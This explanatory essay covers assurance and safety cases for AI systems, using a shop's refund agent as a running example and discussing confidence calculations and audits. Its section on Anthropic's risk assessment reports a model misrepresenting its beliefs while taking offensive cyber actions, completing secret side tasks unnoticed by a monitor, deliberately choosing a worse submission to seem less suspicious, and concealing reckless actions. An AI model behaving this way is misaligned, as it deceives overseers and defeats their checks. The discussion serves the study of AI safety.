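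A model's statements about its situation are unreliable evidence. In its assessment of a group of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, while connected to the real internet, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. It had clear evidence to the contrary, and its actions were consistent with knowing that the internet was real. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. An assessor who had accepted the model's stated belief would have blamed its actions on a misunderstanding and expected its behaviour to improve once the misunderstanding was corrected.

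### Anthropic's argument from finding nothing

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) applies the substitution to a much harder claim than the shop's. The claim is that Mythos Preview, which the company's staff were already using heavily, would not try to do things like sabotage safety research or plant weaknesses in code. The company found no sign of hidden harmful goals, but it did find that the model sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task.

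According to the report, this leaves two main possibilities. Either the model has no unknown dangerous tendencies, or it has some and the assessment missed them. The assessment could have missed them because the model hid them or because nothing in the assessment brought them out. These possibilities cover everything by definition, so what remains is to show that both ways of missing a dangerous tendency are unlikely.

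Anthropic argues that the model isn't good enough at keeping secrets to hide successfully. In one set of tests, the model had to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded in about 3.8% of the runs with long written reasoning, compared with about zero for earlier models. It also failed to protect a secret password over long conversations.

This step of the argument is partly circular. The low scores for secrecy are meant to show that the model couldn't fool the other tests. But a model that wanted to seem harmless would have a reason to do badly on secrecy tests too, and Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview can probably recognise them as tests. In one run of a different test, the model chose a worse-scoring submission to look less suspicious. Anthropic replies that the scores on the side tasks fit the trend across several generations of models, and that the model probably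 couldn't imitate this trend without leaving traces in its reasoning. On two other secrecy-related tests, the older Claude Opus 4.6 did better, which the company admits is surprising. Anthropic's reply is reasonable for a model with modest secrecy skills, but it becomes weaker as models become more capable.

Anthropic relies mainly on its own staff's real work with the model to address the possibility that nothing brought out the behaviour. This work is plentiful and avoids the problem of the model recognising tests. Attempts to conceal a reckless action, or dishonesty about one, appeared in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's outputs, or 2 in a million. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 1.5 million independent samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case at that rate. The company acknowledges that everyday work is less varied and less hostile than a good test, and that a new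 tool or a new way of using the model could bring out behaviour not seen before.

It concludes with "moderate confidence" that the model has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still cites the alignment assessment as one reason to think that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

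Outside readers have questioned how much such evidence shows. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that a later Anthropic document is sometimes more reassuring than its evidence justifies, partly because the AI judges in the assessment closely resemble the model they judge. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively accepts Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment risk in November's Mythos 5.2, but complains that the company makes borderline risk decisions by gathering data and then going by feel.

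### How much a clean audit should change a belief

The missing quantity in "we looked and found nothing" is the chance that the search would have found something. Let π be the probability, before the audit, that the model is dangerously misaligned, and d the probability that the audit detects such a model. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is

π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

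With π at 5% and d at 80%, this is 0.01/0.96, or about 1%. If d is only 20%, it is 0.04/0.99, or about 4%, so the audit has barely changed the initial 5%. These numbers are invented, and the table adds a more pessimistic starting point.

| Chance that the audit detects a misaligned model | After a clean result, starting from 5% | After a clean result, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
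| 50% | 2.6% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 16.7% |

Two people can therefore read the same clean report and reasonably disagree by a factor of four about the remaining risk, if one trusts the audit and the other doesn't. Evidence about d might settle their disagreement, but more detail about the clean result won't.

The best available evidence comes from training models to misbehave and checking whether auditors notice. Anthropic had run four such exercises by April, and its auditing methods succeeded in all but the latest. The model in that exercise put bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file, and the audit never triggered this behaviour. Anthropic adds that its separate monitoring does detect the behaviour, and that its staff's current use of models would not trigger it.

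Four trials are too few to establish that d is about 75%, even though three succeeded. An audit that detects only 25% of misaligned models would succeed at least three times in four about one time in twenty. If d is 25%, a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment only from 5% to 3.8%. The exercises also differed in their models and methods, so they are not four samples from one population. The company worked hard to make the misbehaviour difficult to discover in only one of them, whereas a model that was misaligned by accident and knew about audits might work to hide its own misbehaviour.

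False alarms have little effect on how much a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment. If the audit detects 80% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones, a clean result still lowers that probability from 5% to about 1.3%. False alarms matter more when the audit flags a model, because the probability that the model is misaligned is then only about 17%, and a developer under pressure to release it may assume that the audit was wrong.

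The developer may instead retrain the model and repeat the audit. Suppose retraining fixes the misalignment half the time. If the audit can still detect 80% of the failed repairs, a model that passes the second audit has a 17% chance of being misaligned. But if the developer trained on cases like those in the audit, as Anthropic did with its dilemmas, the audit may now detect only 20% of failed repairs, and that chance rises to 44%.

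## Doubts about the argument and how confidence combines

Critics have long said that people who write safety cases choose the answer first and look for reasons afterwards, like a developer who dismisses a failed audit because the launch date is close. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who wrote it had assumed from the outset that the Nimrod was safe, because the type had been flying for some 30 years, and had missed serious design faults. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues more generally that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, so their job should be to look for ways in which it is unsafe.

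Barrett and colleagues expect the same problem in safety cases for frontier AI, because a developer writing about its own model wants a particular conclusion. The bias can enter before anyone starts writing the argument. For example, a team that hopes to show that its model is bad at hacking may, without being dishonest, pick test tasks that the model happens to do poorly on.

Their remedy is to test the case by adversarial argument, as courts do. The team that writes the case may argue for safety as hard as it likes, provided that other people argue just as hard against it, starting with members of the same team, then colleagues who had no part in the case, then outsiders. One exercise they recommend is the pre-mortem, in which the team supposes that the case has failed and asks for the most likely reason. They also cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of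 accidental launch. One person involved credited the discovery partly to the reviewers' mindset, since they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

But a court also has a judge who works for neither side. At OpenAI, the company's own managers would hold the veto over a training run, so even a good prosecutor might lose. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows that outside review of AI safety cases has at least begun.

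### Recording doubts in the case

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) puts critics' objections in the diagram because they are easily lost in meeting notes. Anyone who doubts part of the case attaches a red oval to it, which at first may contain only "I think there is something wrong here". Until somebody investigates, the doubted claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim, count as unsupported. The investigator refines the doubt into a specific defeater with its own argument.

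Suppose a reviewer of the refund agent's case attaches the defeater "no test request came with a photograph" to the claim that the 2,000 test requests represent real ones. If customers do send photographs, the defeater stands, and the shop has to test requests that include them, stop allowing them, or openly accept the risk. If the chat cannot receive photographs, the shop can refute the defeater by showing this. A refuted defeater no longer affects the argument, but it stays on file so that the next reviewer with the same worry can find the answer.

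If a defeater stands, the claim is unsupported but not necessarily false, because the agent may still handle photographs well. The software that Bloomfield and colleagues describe therefore uses three values (true, false and unsupported). GSN has an extension for the same purpose, which marks challenges with special arrows and defeated goals with a large X, but experts must judge how a defeat affects the goals above.

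Recording doubts about an argument does not help people think of them. Bloomfield and colleagues compare a defeater for an argument to a hazard for a system, and a list of defeaters shares the main weakness of a hazard list, which is that nobody can be sure it is complete. A case with 40 refuted defeaters looks well examined even if its authors chose ones that were easy to refute. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) builds on Assurance 2.0 but still lists the handling of defeaters and confirmation bias among its limitations.

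Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence in the case or only restore it to its level before the doubt. The arithmetic for clean audits suggests that a search that turns up only refutable doubts should raise confidence to the extent that the searchers would have found a real flaw if there had been one. Refuting a list of doubts that the case's writers drew up themselves in an afternoon should therefore raise it very little.

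### Arguing by elimination

Some authors write the whole case as an attempt to refute the claim "the system is unsafe". The engineers Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein based this method, called eliminative argument, on Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that scientists could establish a theory by refuting all the reasons why it might be false.

Bloomfield and colleagues represent this with an exact defeater, whose claim is the negation of the claim it is attached to, so one is true exactly when the other is false. The photograph defeater is not exact, because refuting it would remove only one reason to doubt the tests.

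Let U be "the agent causes unacceptable loss". The author lists three ways this could happen: the agent reveals customers' data (r₁), pays refunds above its limit (r₂) or gives false answers (r₃). Suppose the author refutes all three. U is then false, provided that

U IMPLIES (r₁ OR r₂ OR r₃)

In words, the agent causes unacceptable loss only if one of the three happens. It is usually easier to show the converse, that any one of the three would be enough to cause unacceptable loss. But with only the converse, ruling out all three doesn't rule out unacceptable loss, just as learning that somebody is not in Paris doesn't show that they are not in France. Under the rules that Bloomfield and colleagues give for their software, the claim "unsafe" only becomes unsupported when every listed reason for it turns out false, and the author needs a stronger premise to make it false.

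The premise that the author needs is logically equivalent to

(NOT r₁ AND NOT r₂ AND NOT r₃) IMPLIES NOT U

This is the ordinary split by subproperty, which argues that an agent causes no unacceptable loss if it protects data, obeys its limit and answers accurately. The negative argument therefore needs the same completeness sideclaim as the positive one. The customers who got a refund as well as a new coffee machine are a counterexample to both arguments.

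The advantage of elimination is psychological. Somebody looking for ways the agent could lose money may well think of the coffee machine, which somebody trying to show that it doesn't lose money would probably miss. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer positive cases and accept negative arguments mainly as a protection against bias. That preference seems right, because a reader of a positive case can at least see what is claimed about the system.

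### Language models as reviewers

Reviewing a case by hand is slow. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to review four published GSN cases. The models had to check whether the argument could be followed, whether the diagram was well formed, whether it was complete and unambiguous, and whether there were defeaters.

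The reviews were most useful on the form of the diagram. The models usually found at least half of the duplicated labels, and some identified a goal with nothing beneath it. But they also missed some undeveloped goals and invented elements that were not in the diagram. In the case for a pain-relief pump, two goals had the label G3. Only one lacked support, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both did. The reviews also included complaints about supporting documents that nobody had given the models. When the models scored the cases from 1 to 5, their scores agreed about as often as chance would predict.

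These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and current ones probably make fewer such slips. The more lasting limit is that the diagram lacks some of the information a reviewer needs. An ordinary program could find a duplicated label from the diagram alone, but whether the list of hazards is complete depends on the shop, its customers and the agent, so a reviewer who has only the diagram can ask about it but cannot settle it.

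Language models can also propose defeaters, though people disagree about which ones are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined two safety experts' ratings of 171 generated defeaters concerning a car's cruise control and the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. The experts scored whether each defeater identified a flaw, located it and explained it. Their agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the explanations in the cruise control case, they gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters (56%), where chance alone would have produced 57%. Chance agreement was high because both experts gave most explanations the top score, and this lowers the result on this scale even when raters often agree.

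Rohlinger and colleagues then trained an automatic rater, which reached an average score of 0.84 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. They trained it on defeaters that the experts had agreed about, so it imitates the experts consistently on clear cases. It had no right answers to learn from for disputed defeaters, where a second opinion would be most useful.

### What a confidence figure means

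Once the authors have answered or accepted the doubts, a manager may still want to know how sure they are. Confidence in a claim is an assessor's degree of belief that it is true, which is easy to confuse with a probability stated in the claim. For example, "The agent decides at most 1 request in 1,000 wrongly" states a rate, and an assessor might be 90% confident that the rate is that low. Barrett and colleagues point out that an author can trade confidence against the probability claimed, because assessors will have less confidence in a claim of "no risk" than in a claim that losses above some figure have at most a stated probability.

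People disagree about whether to express confidence in numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example on each side. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American decision-makers read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which a percentage would have prevented. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried about how the space shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that left out much of this uncertainty. As a compromise, Bloomfield and Rushby propose that assessors first check the logic, then deal with the defeaters, and calculate confidence only for an argument that has survived both.

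An assessor first estimates how probable a claim is given the evidence for it, but the estimate may be high only because the assessor already believed the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore also compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. When an audit that never raises false alarms finds no misalignment, the ratio of these two likelihoods is 5 if the audit detects 80% of misaligned models and 1.25 if it detects 20%.

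### Five ways to combine three numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby compare several rules for combining confidence, using the example of a claim that rests on three subclaims in which an assessor has confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. In the table, c₁ to c₃ are the confidences, d₁ to d₃ are the doubts (1 minus each confidence), and w₁ to w₃ are weights that add up to 1.

| Rule | Formula | Result | When it applies |
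|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃), or 0 if this is negative | 0.55 | All three must be true, and nothing is known about how they are related |
| Product | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | 0.612 | All three must be true, and they are independent |
| Conditional chain | c₁ × P(c₂ given c₁) × P(c₃ given c₁ and c₂) | 0.761 | All three must be true, and each builds on the ones before |
| Weighted partition | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ | 0.865 | Each covers a separate part of the parent claim |
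| Diversity | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | 0.997 | Each supports the whole parent claim in a different way, and their doubts are independent |

The results run from 0.55 to 0.997 because the rules give the probabilities of different things.

The first three rules all give the probability that every subclaim is true. Sum of doubts assumes the worst case, in which the doubts of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 never overlap, so they add up to 0.45 and leave a probability of 0.55. If the subclaims are independent, some of the doubts overlap and the probability rises to 0.612. The chain suits a sequence such as the one for disputed payments, where the bank's notice arrives in time, the software matches it to the order, and staff deal with the request. Bloomfield and Rushby assume that the second subclaim has a probability of 0.89 if the first is true, and the third 0.95 if both are, which gives 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.761.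 However the subclaims are related, the probability that all three are true cannot exceed 0.8, the probability of the least likely one.

Suppose the shop uses diverse methods to support the claim "no refund exceeds £200": inspecting the payment software's code, testing it and a mathematical proof. Each method would be enough if it were sound, so the claim loses its support only if all three fail, and the probability of that is 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.003. This calculation assumes that the doubts about each method are independent. If whatever undermines the strongest method also undermines the others, the three together give no more confidence than the strongest alone, 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which two methods at 49% each yield 74% if they are independent. Without that assumption, the true value could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

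The partition rule is a weighted average. Suppose half the refund requests concern lost parcels, 30% faulty goods and 20% changes of mind, and the three confidences are the probabilities that the agent handles each kind properly. The probability that it handles the next request properly is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.865.

Under all five rules, the assessor then multiplies the result by the confidence in the sideclaim, which can have odd effects. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the two methods are different enough, the figure drops to about 89.5%, which is lower than for testing alone. The multiplication assumes that the claim has no support whenever the sideclaim is false. The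 tests would still give it some support, so the figure is too low, which is the safer direction for an error.

### An average of hazards

The partition rule errs in the other direction. Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to a system with two hazards. They put 60% of the risk on the first hazard alone, 30% on the second alone and 10% on everything else, with confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three branches. The rule gives

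0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.905

The probability that all three subclaims are true is much lower than 90.5%. If they are independent, it is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 68.4%. No matter how they are related, it lies between 65% and 80%.

The calculation gives the right probability when exactly one branch will apply, as with the next refund request, which will be of only one kind. But over a month, a shop will face impostors, disputed payments and situations nobody listed, so the claim that the agent causes no unacceptable loss in that month requires every branch to hold.

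The 90.5% is the share of the risk, as weighted by the assessors, that the case is expected to address, while the 68.4% is the chance that the case has no gaps. A manager who confused the two would put the chance of a gap at 9.5% when it is nearly 32%.

Bloomfield and Rushby knowingly depart from the logic of the argument, which requires every subclaim to be true. They used to recommend the product and the sum of doubts, but gave them up for general use because the results were always very low near the top of a case and hardly depended on the shape of the argument. Barrett and colleagues noticed a related fault, that a more thorough case with more claims tends to get a lower score. These are fair complaints about a scoring system, but an argument that needs a hundred doubtful claims to be true is itself doubtful, so the low score may be correct.

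### Confidence in the seven-day shutdown

Barrett and colleagues applied the older rules to one small part of the cyber inability case, the seven-day limit on detecting a new kind of attack and withdrawing the model. Its seven components are evidence and a sideclaim for each of the three activities, plus the sideclaim that no time is lost between them. To reach 95% confidence in the claim, with equal confidence in all seven components, the developer needs about 99.3% in each, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. Both rules give almost the same answer. With a hundred components, each would need about 99.95%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such figures for claims about what people will do.

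Their illustrative figures for the three activities were far lower. As Bloomfield and Rushby report them, confidence was 48% for detecting the attack within a day, 81% for revising the safety case within five days and 56% for taking the model offline within a day after that. Summing the doubts gives zero confidence, while multiplying the three confidences gives about 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby agree with the 22%. Each subclaim assumes that the previous activity succeeded, so the figures are conditional probabilities and their product is exact, given the inputs.

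The inputs were invented for the example, but the calculation is useful for comparing changes. Raising confidence in detection from 48% to 90% would lift the total to about 41%, while raising confidence in the revision of the safety case to 100% would lift it only to 27%. The model also stays online for up to five days while people revise the safety case, which is odd. A developer that shut the model down first and revised the safety case afterwards would remove one step from the chain and most of the delay.

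Barrett and colleagues tried using a panel of language models as a source of real inputs. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everybody's answers and revise their own. Their 50 experts were all copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each told to play one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. The panel went through up to five rounds, stopping early if the estimates came close together. The researchers then calculated a final figure, giving more weight to the copies whose answers had varied least from round to round.

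They first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. By their measure, its probabilities matched how often events happened more closely than those of the site's human forecasters did. They then asked it how likely each of the eight defeaters in the cyber template was to stand. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including the objection that developers have strong reasons not to shut a product down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and get round fine-tuning. Its answers were similar across ten repetitions.

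That consistency shows that the method is repeatable, which human panels often are not. It is weak evidence of accuracy, because 50 copies of one model have learned from the same text and will tend to make the same mistakes, whatever roles they play. Giving more weight to steady answers could even favour a copy that ignores good arguments from the others. The Metaculus questions also had answers that somebody could check within months, whereas few developers have ever had to decide whether to withdraw a profitable model. Barrett and colleagues suggest including human experts in the panel.

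### Graydon and Holloway's objections

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 methods for putting numbers on confidence and found that all of them could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the main counterexamples and respond to them.

In one example, a claim has 20 subclaims, 19 of them strong and one very weak. If the 19 are at 99% and the last is at 10%, the average is still about 95%, and the case looks fine. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors check the logic before they consider the average. No assessor would accept the weak subclaim as true, so the case would go no further until somebody repaired it. This reply works for a subclaim at 10%, but assessors might well accept one at 70% as true, and the average would then be about 98%. Bloomfield and Rushby would use the individual figures to find such weak subclaims, which is sensible, but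 a manager who sees only the overall figure would not know that there was one.

Another counterexample concerns how an author divides a claim. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author splits the first into ten smaller ones, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% although nothing about the system has changed. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because a partition should follow natural divisions and each tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. A simpler answer is to keep the weights fixed, so that the ten smaller subclaims share the half of the risk that the original carried and the result stays at 72.5%. The weights then need a justification that does not depend on the number of subclaims.

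The third counterexample is the most relevant to a hazard split. In a method by Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, reducing confidence that the list of hazards is complete from 99.9% to 0.01% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from about 90% to 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby instead multiply by confidence in the sideclaim, which here is that the list is complete, so on the same figures their result falls from 89.9% to 0.009%. This avoids the counterexample, but it also means that no case can score higher than the assessor's confidence that its list is complete.

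The replies show that the new rules avoid the particular absurdities that Graydon and Holloway found, but not that anyone can supply good numerical inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that surveys find people who work on assurance cases have little enthusiasm for such numbers, and that some doubt quantitative methods give trustworthy results. They offer their own method as a supplement, for comparing arguments and deciding where to spend effort.

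### Inputs that nobody has for learned behaviour

The shop could fill in most of the formulas for the refund agent's payment software, because its records show how often banks report disputes and its engineers know which parts share a database. But three of the inputs are largely missing for the language model.

Setting the weights requires dividing the total risk among the hazards, including unidentified ones. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, "everything else" had 10% of the risk and 80% confidence. Suppose it really has 40% of the risk and warrants 50% confidence, and the two named hazards keep their relative shares of the remaining risk. Overall confidence then drops from 90.5% to 75%. Test results cannot show which figures are right, because the testers wrote their tests for hazards they knew about.

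Independence is doubtful too, because the same model answers customers, reads records and approves refunds, so one misunderstanding can falsify all three subclaims. This dependence makes the product rule's result too low, because subclaims that fail together also hold together more often. When arguments depend on each other, the diversity rule gives too high a result, perhaps by a lot. If the shop tests the agent with one language model and reviews its decisions with another that learned from much the same text, two arguments at 90% might together be worth 99% or barely more than 90%.

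The probability that the list of hazards is complete is the hardest to estimate, and it multiplies all the others. An assessor who puts 95% on "we have listed every important way this model could cause loss" has no record of similar lists for similar models to check the figure against. An engineer assessing a new type of valve can at least count how often the hazard lists for earlier valves turned out to be incomplete.

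The shop can still calculate what it would cost to be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

where P is confidence in the argument, R₁ is the expected loss if the argument is right and R₂ is the expected loss if it is wrong. Say that the shop is 90% confident, expects to lose £900 a month if its argument holds, and would otherwise lose £12,000 to a slow fault that never triggers the daily stop on refunds. The expected loss is then 0.9 × £900 + 0.1 × £12,000 = £2,010, and more than half of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

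Raising confidence to 99% would cut the expected loss to about £1,010, but nobody knows what evidence would justify the extra nine percentage points. Suppose a member of staff instead checks a sample of refunds every week and catches the fault after seven days, when it has cost £2,800. The expected loss would fall to about £1,090, and the shop would not need to know beforehand what the fault would be.

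## Revising the case as new behaviour is found

When the weekly sample reveals a fault, the shop has to repair the refund agent and then revise its assurance case. Engineers usually revise a conventional system's case because somebody has changed the design, but the refund agent's case may need revising because the shop has just noticed behaviour that nobody chose. Somebody has to keep looking for such behaviour and working out which claims it affects.

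A discovery can make a subclaim false, call for a new branch, or change what a term in the top-level claim covers. A single new tool may do all three. For example, the shop might let the agent change the delivery address on orders that have not yet left the warehouse.

It turns out that the agent tries to avoid mistakes by asking for confirmation before each change, for example, "Shall I send this to your new address instead of 14 Mill Lane?" Anyone with an order number can now learn where the customer lives. The subclaim that the agent keeps customers' data confidential has become false, although nobody changed the model or the order records.

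The tool also lets an impostor send somebody else's £900 television to an empty flat. The cap on refunds doesn't prevent this, because the agent isn't issuing a refund. The author split the top-level claim by the agent's permitted actions, so address changes need their own branch. The author could have predicted this, because the sideclaim that the agent can cause loss only by answering customers, reading records or issuing refunds became false when the tool went live, though only testing was likely to reveal the question about Mill Lane.

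The term "unacceptable loss" is now unclear as well. The firm set its limit of £10,000 a month with refunds and compensation in mind, so it had not needed to choose between valuing stolen goods at shop price and at cost. If impostors steal 12 televisions in a month, the firm has lost £10,800 at shop prices, but only £7,200 if each set cost it £600. The top-level claim is false at shop prices and may be true at cost. The definition of "this deployment" also needs updating because it lists the old permissions.

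The payment software has not changed, so the shop can keep its evidence for the £200 cap. But it should rerun the 2,000 simulated requests, because the testers ran them on an agent without the new tool. Tool descriptions are part of the language model's prompt, so adding one might affect how the agent decides an ordinary refund.

### Claims tied to measurements

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes automating part of this work. As Lee and colleagues describe the proposal, the developer links claims to "safety performance indicators", figures measured while the system is in use, and software helps people revise the case. If the developer sets an acceptable range for each indicator beforehand, a value outside that range can trigger a review.

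The shop's calculation of double payments, for example, assumed that 1% of refund requests concern a disputed payment. The shop could track that share and review the claim about double payments if the share passes 2%, even if no double payment has been found. Tracking an assumption this way can give a warning before any harm occurs.

An indicator can sometimes reveal a hazard that nobody has defined. Suppose refunds average £2,000 a day with a standard deviation of £500, and each day is independent of the others. Weekly refunds then average £14,000, with a standard deviation of about £1,320. If the shop reviews every week that is more than two standard deviations above the average, chance alone will cause about one false alarm a year. A fault that adds £400 a day to refunds would raise the weekly total by £2,800. It would trigger a review in its first week slightly more than half the time,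 and within two weeks about four times in five.

The indicator measures the loss itself, so nobody has to think of the fault beforehand. The shop has no such total for leaked addresses. Refunds stay normal when the agent mentions Mill Lane, and most customers who live there never find out. Complaints are the closest measure, but they could fall because the agent gets better at talking people out of complaining. An indicator can therefore reveal an undefined hazard only if it measures the harm or something that the harm reliably changes, and somebody still has to find the cause.

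Lee and colleagues found that at most 10% of the studies they reviewed linked claims both to monitoring in use and to decisions about the system. The obstacles they list include the volume of live data, the lack of common standards, and the difficulty of updating an argument automatically when behaviour changes. The last seems the hardest, because software can withdraw support from a claim when a figure goes out of range, but writing the new branch about address changes takes some understanding of the shop. Lee and colleagues suggest that language models could draft such revisions for people to check.

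### Templates for claims that will change

Lee and colleagues' own templates sort the parts of an AI safety case into types, which may overlap.

| Type | What the author claims or argues | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion-based claim | The system is safe, either outright or compared with another | The agent pays no more wrong refunds than staff did |
| Constrained claim | The system is safe within stated limits | The agent is safe in text chats about UK orders |
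| Capability-based claim | The system is safe because of what it cannot or will not do | The agent cannot refund more than £200 |
| Demonstrative argument | Several layers of protection together meet the criteria | The prompt, the payment software and staff checks each do their part |
| Comparative argument | The system does no worse than a baseline | Staff and agent decided the same requests |
| Risk-based argument | The estimated risk is below a limit, or the developer followed a recognised framework | Expected losses are below £10,000 a month |
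| Causal argument | The developer found the cause of a failure and removed it | The agent no longer repeats old addresses |
| Capability-oriented argument | Controls or the model's own refusals keep it within bounds | The payment software blocks larger refunds |
| Normative argument | The system follows accepted standards | The shop follows the data regulator's guidance |

Evidence comes in seven types: tests and user studies, benchmark comparisons, risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, records from real use, and studies of the model's internal workings. Some of the reasoning is weaker than its label implies. The argument that a model's built-in refusals prevent unsafe actions is deductive according to Lee and colleagues, but their example generalises from refusals "across tested scenarios".

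They combine these types into four patterns. One covers capability or risk thresholds that may conflict, and the other three cover discovery, updates and comparison with a baseline.

In the discovery pattern, the author claims that the system is safe in a stated context under stated controls. The author then shows that the controls work, explains each hazard found so far and how the developer fixed it, and gives test results for the risk that remains. For the leaked addresses, the fix might be a filter that removes addresses from replies, and the test result would be how often replies still contain one. The pattern handles known hazards well, but for unknown hazards it offers a record of continued searching, which is useful only to the extent that the search is likely to find them.

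The update pattern supports the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe" after a change. Its evidence includes a controlled procedure for making changes, indicators within their ranges, and a comparison showing no statistically significant degradation from the previous version. But an agent that makes three times as many errors as the previous version could pass this comparison. If the old agent gets 2 of 100 test requests wrong and the new one gets 6 wrong, the difference is not statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

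A better requirement is to show that the new version is worse by no more than a stated margin, as Lee and colleagues do in the pattern for baselines. But if the margin allows each of ten updates to raise the error rate by half a percentage point, the tenth version could be five points worse than the original, so the shop should also compare each version with the first one it approved.

### The government tender study

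Lee and colleagues tried the baseline pattern on a pilot system for evaluating government tenders. Normally two people score each tender independently and settle their differences by discussion or through a third person. The pilot replaced one of the two with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that received the tender and the scoring rules in its prompt. Tenders have no known correct scores, so the top-level claim was that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

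The evidence came from 200 synthetic tenders. Pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time on average, and pairs of one person and the AI were inconsistent 2.8% of the time. Both figures were below the 5% limit the researchers had set. They conclude that the government can safely adopt the AI reviewer alongside people or as a partial replacement for them.

These results support a much narrower claim. The researchers also measured fairness and the quality of the reviewers' justifications, but they report figures only for inconsistency, although their definition of risk has nine dimensions, including security and privacy. Consistent reviews can also be wrong, because an AI reviewer that shared its colleague's preference for well-known suppliers would agree with that colleague more often. The researchers don't report a test with bidders who hide instructions to the AI in their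 documents, which a real bidder might have good reason to do.

The numbers are also less reassuring than they look. A gap of 0.2 percentage points on 200 tenders amounts to less than half a tender. Lee and colleagues report with 95% confidence that the inconsistency rate is below 5%, but if each tender counts once, an exact calculation for 6 inconsistent results in 200 gives an upper bound of about 5.8%. The 5% limit also applies to the rate itself, so an AI reviewer with a rate of 4.9% would have met it despite being clearly less consistent than the human pairs.

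### Evidence from development

The tender study tests a finished system, and Feakins and colleagues object to this approach in cases for frontier AI. They want the argument to include decisions made before there is anything to test, such as filtering weapons information out of the training data or considering whether to build a model whose reasoning is harder for people to read.

The top-level goal in their GSN example is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument splits first by hazardous event, with one branch for deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developer's aims) and one for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then splits the control of each event into development, deployment and post-deployment, with evidence under each goal.

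For weapons, they also sketch how a developer might reduce the risk. The training data contain too much dangerous information to remove completely, so the developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this works imperfectly, the developer also trains the model to reason about written safety rules. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including the risk that human feedback can make the model more likely to flatter its users.

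Showing that two events are controlled cannot establish the top-level goal, and Feakins and colleagues say they chose these two from many. Their evidence comes from published research, so the diagram shows how to lay out a case but does not support claims about a particular model. The layout would still help with revision. If monitoring after release found a model giving advice on weapons, reviewers could go straight to the claims about training that should have prevented it.

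Buhl and colleagues apply safety cases to unfinished models as well as finished ones. They think developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and define development as designing, training, fine-tuning and applying safeguards to a system. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that they discuss the earlier stages briefly.

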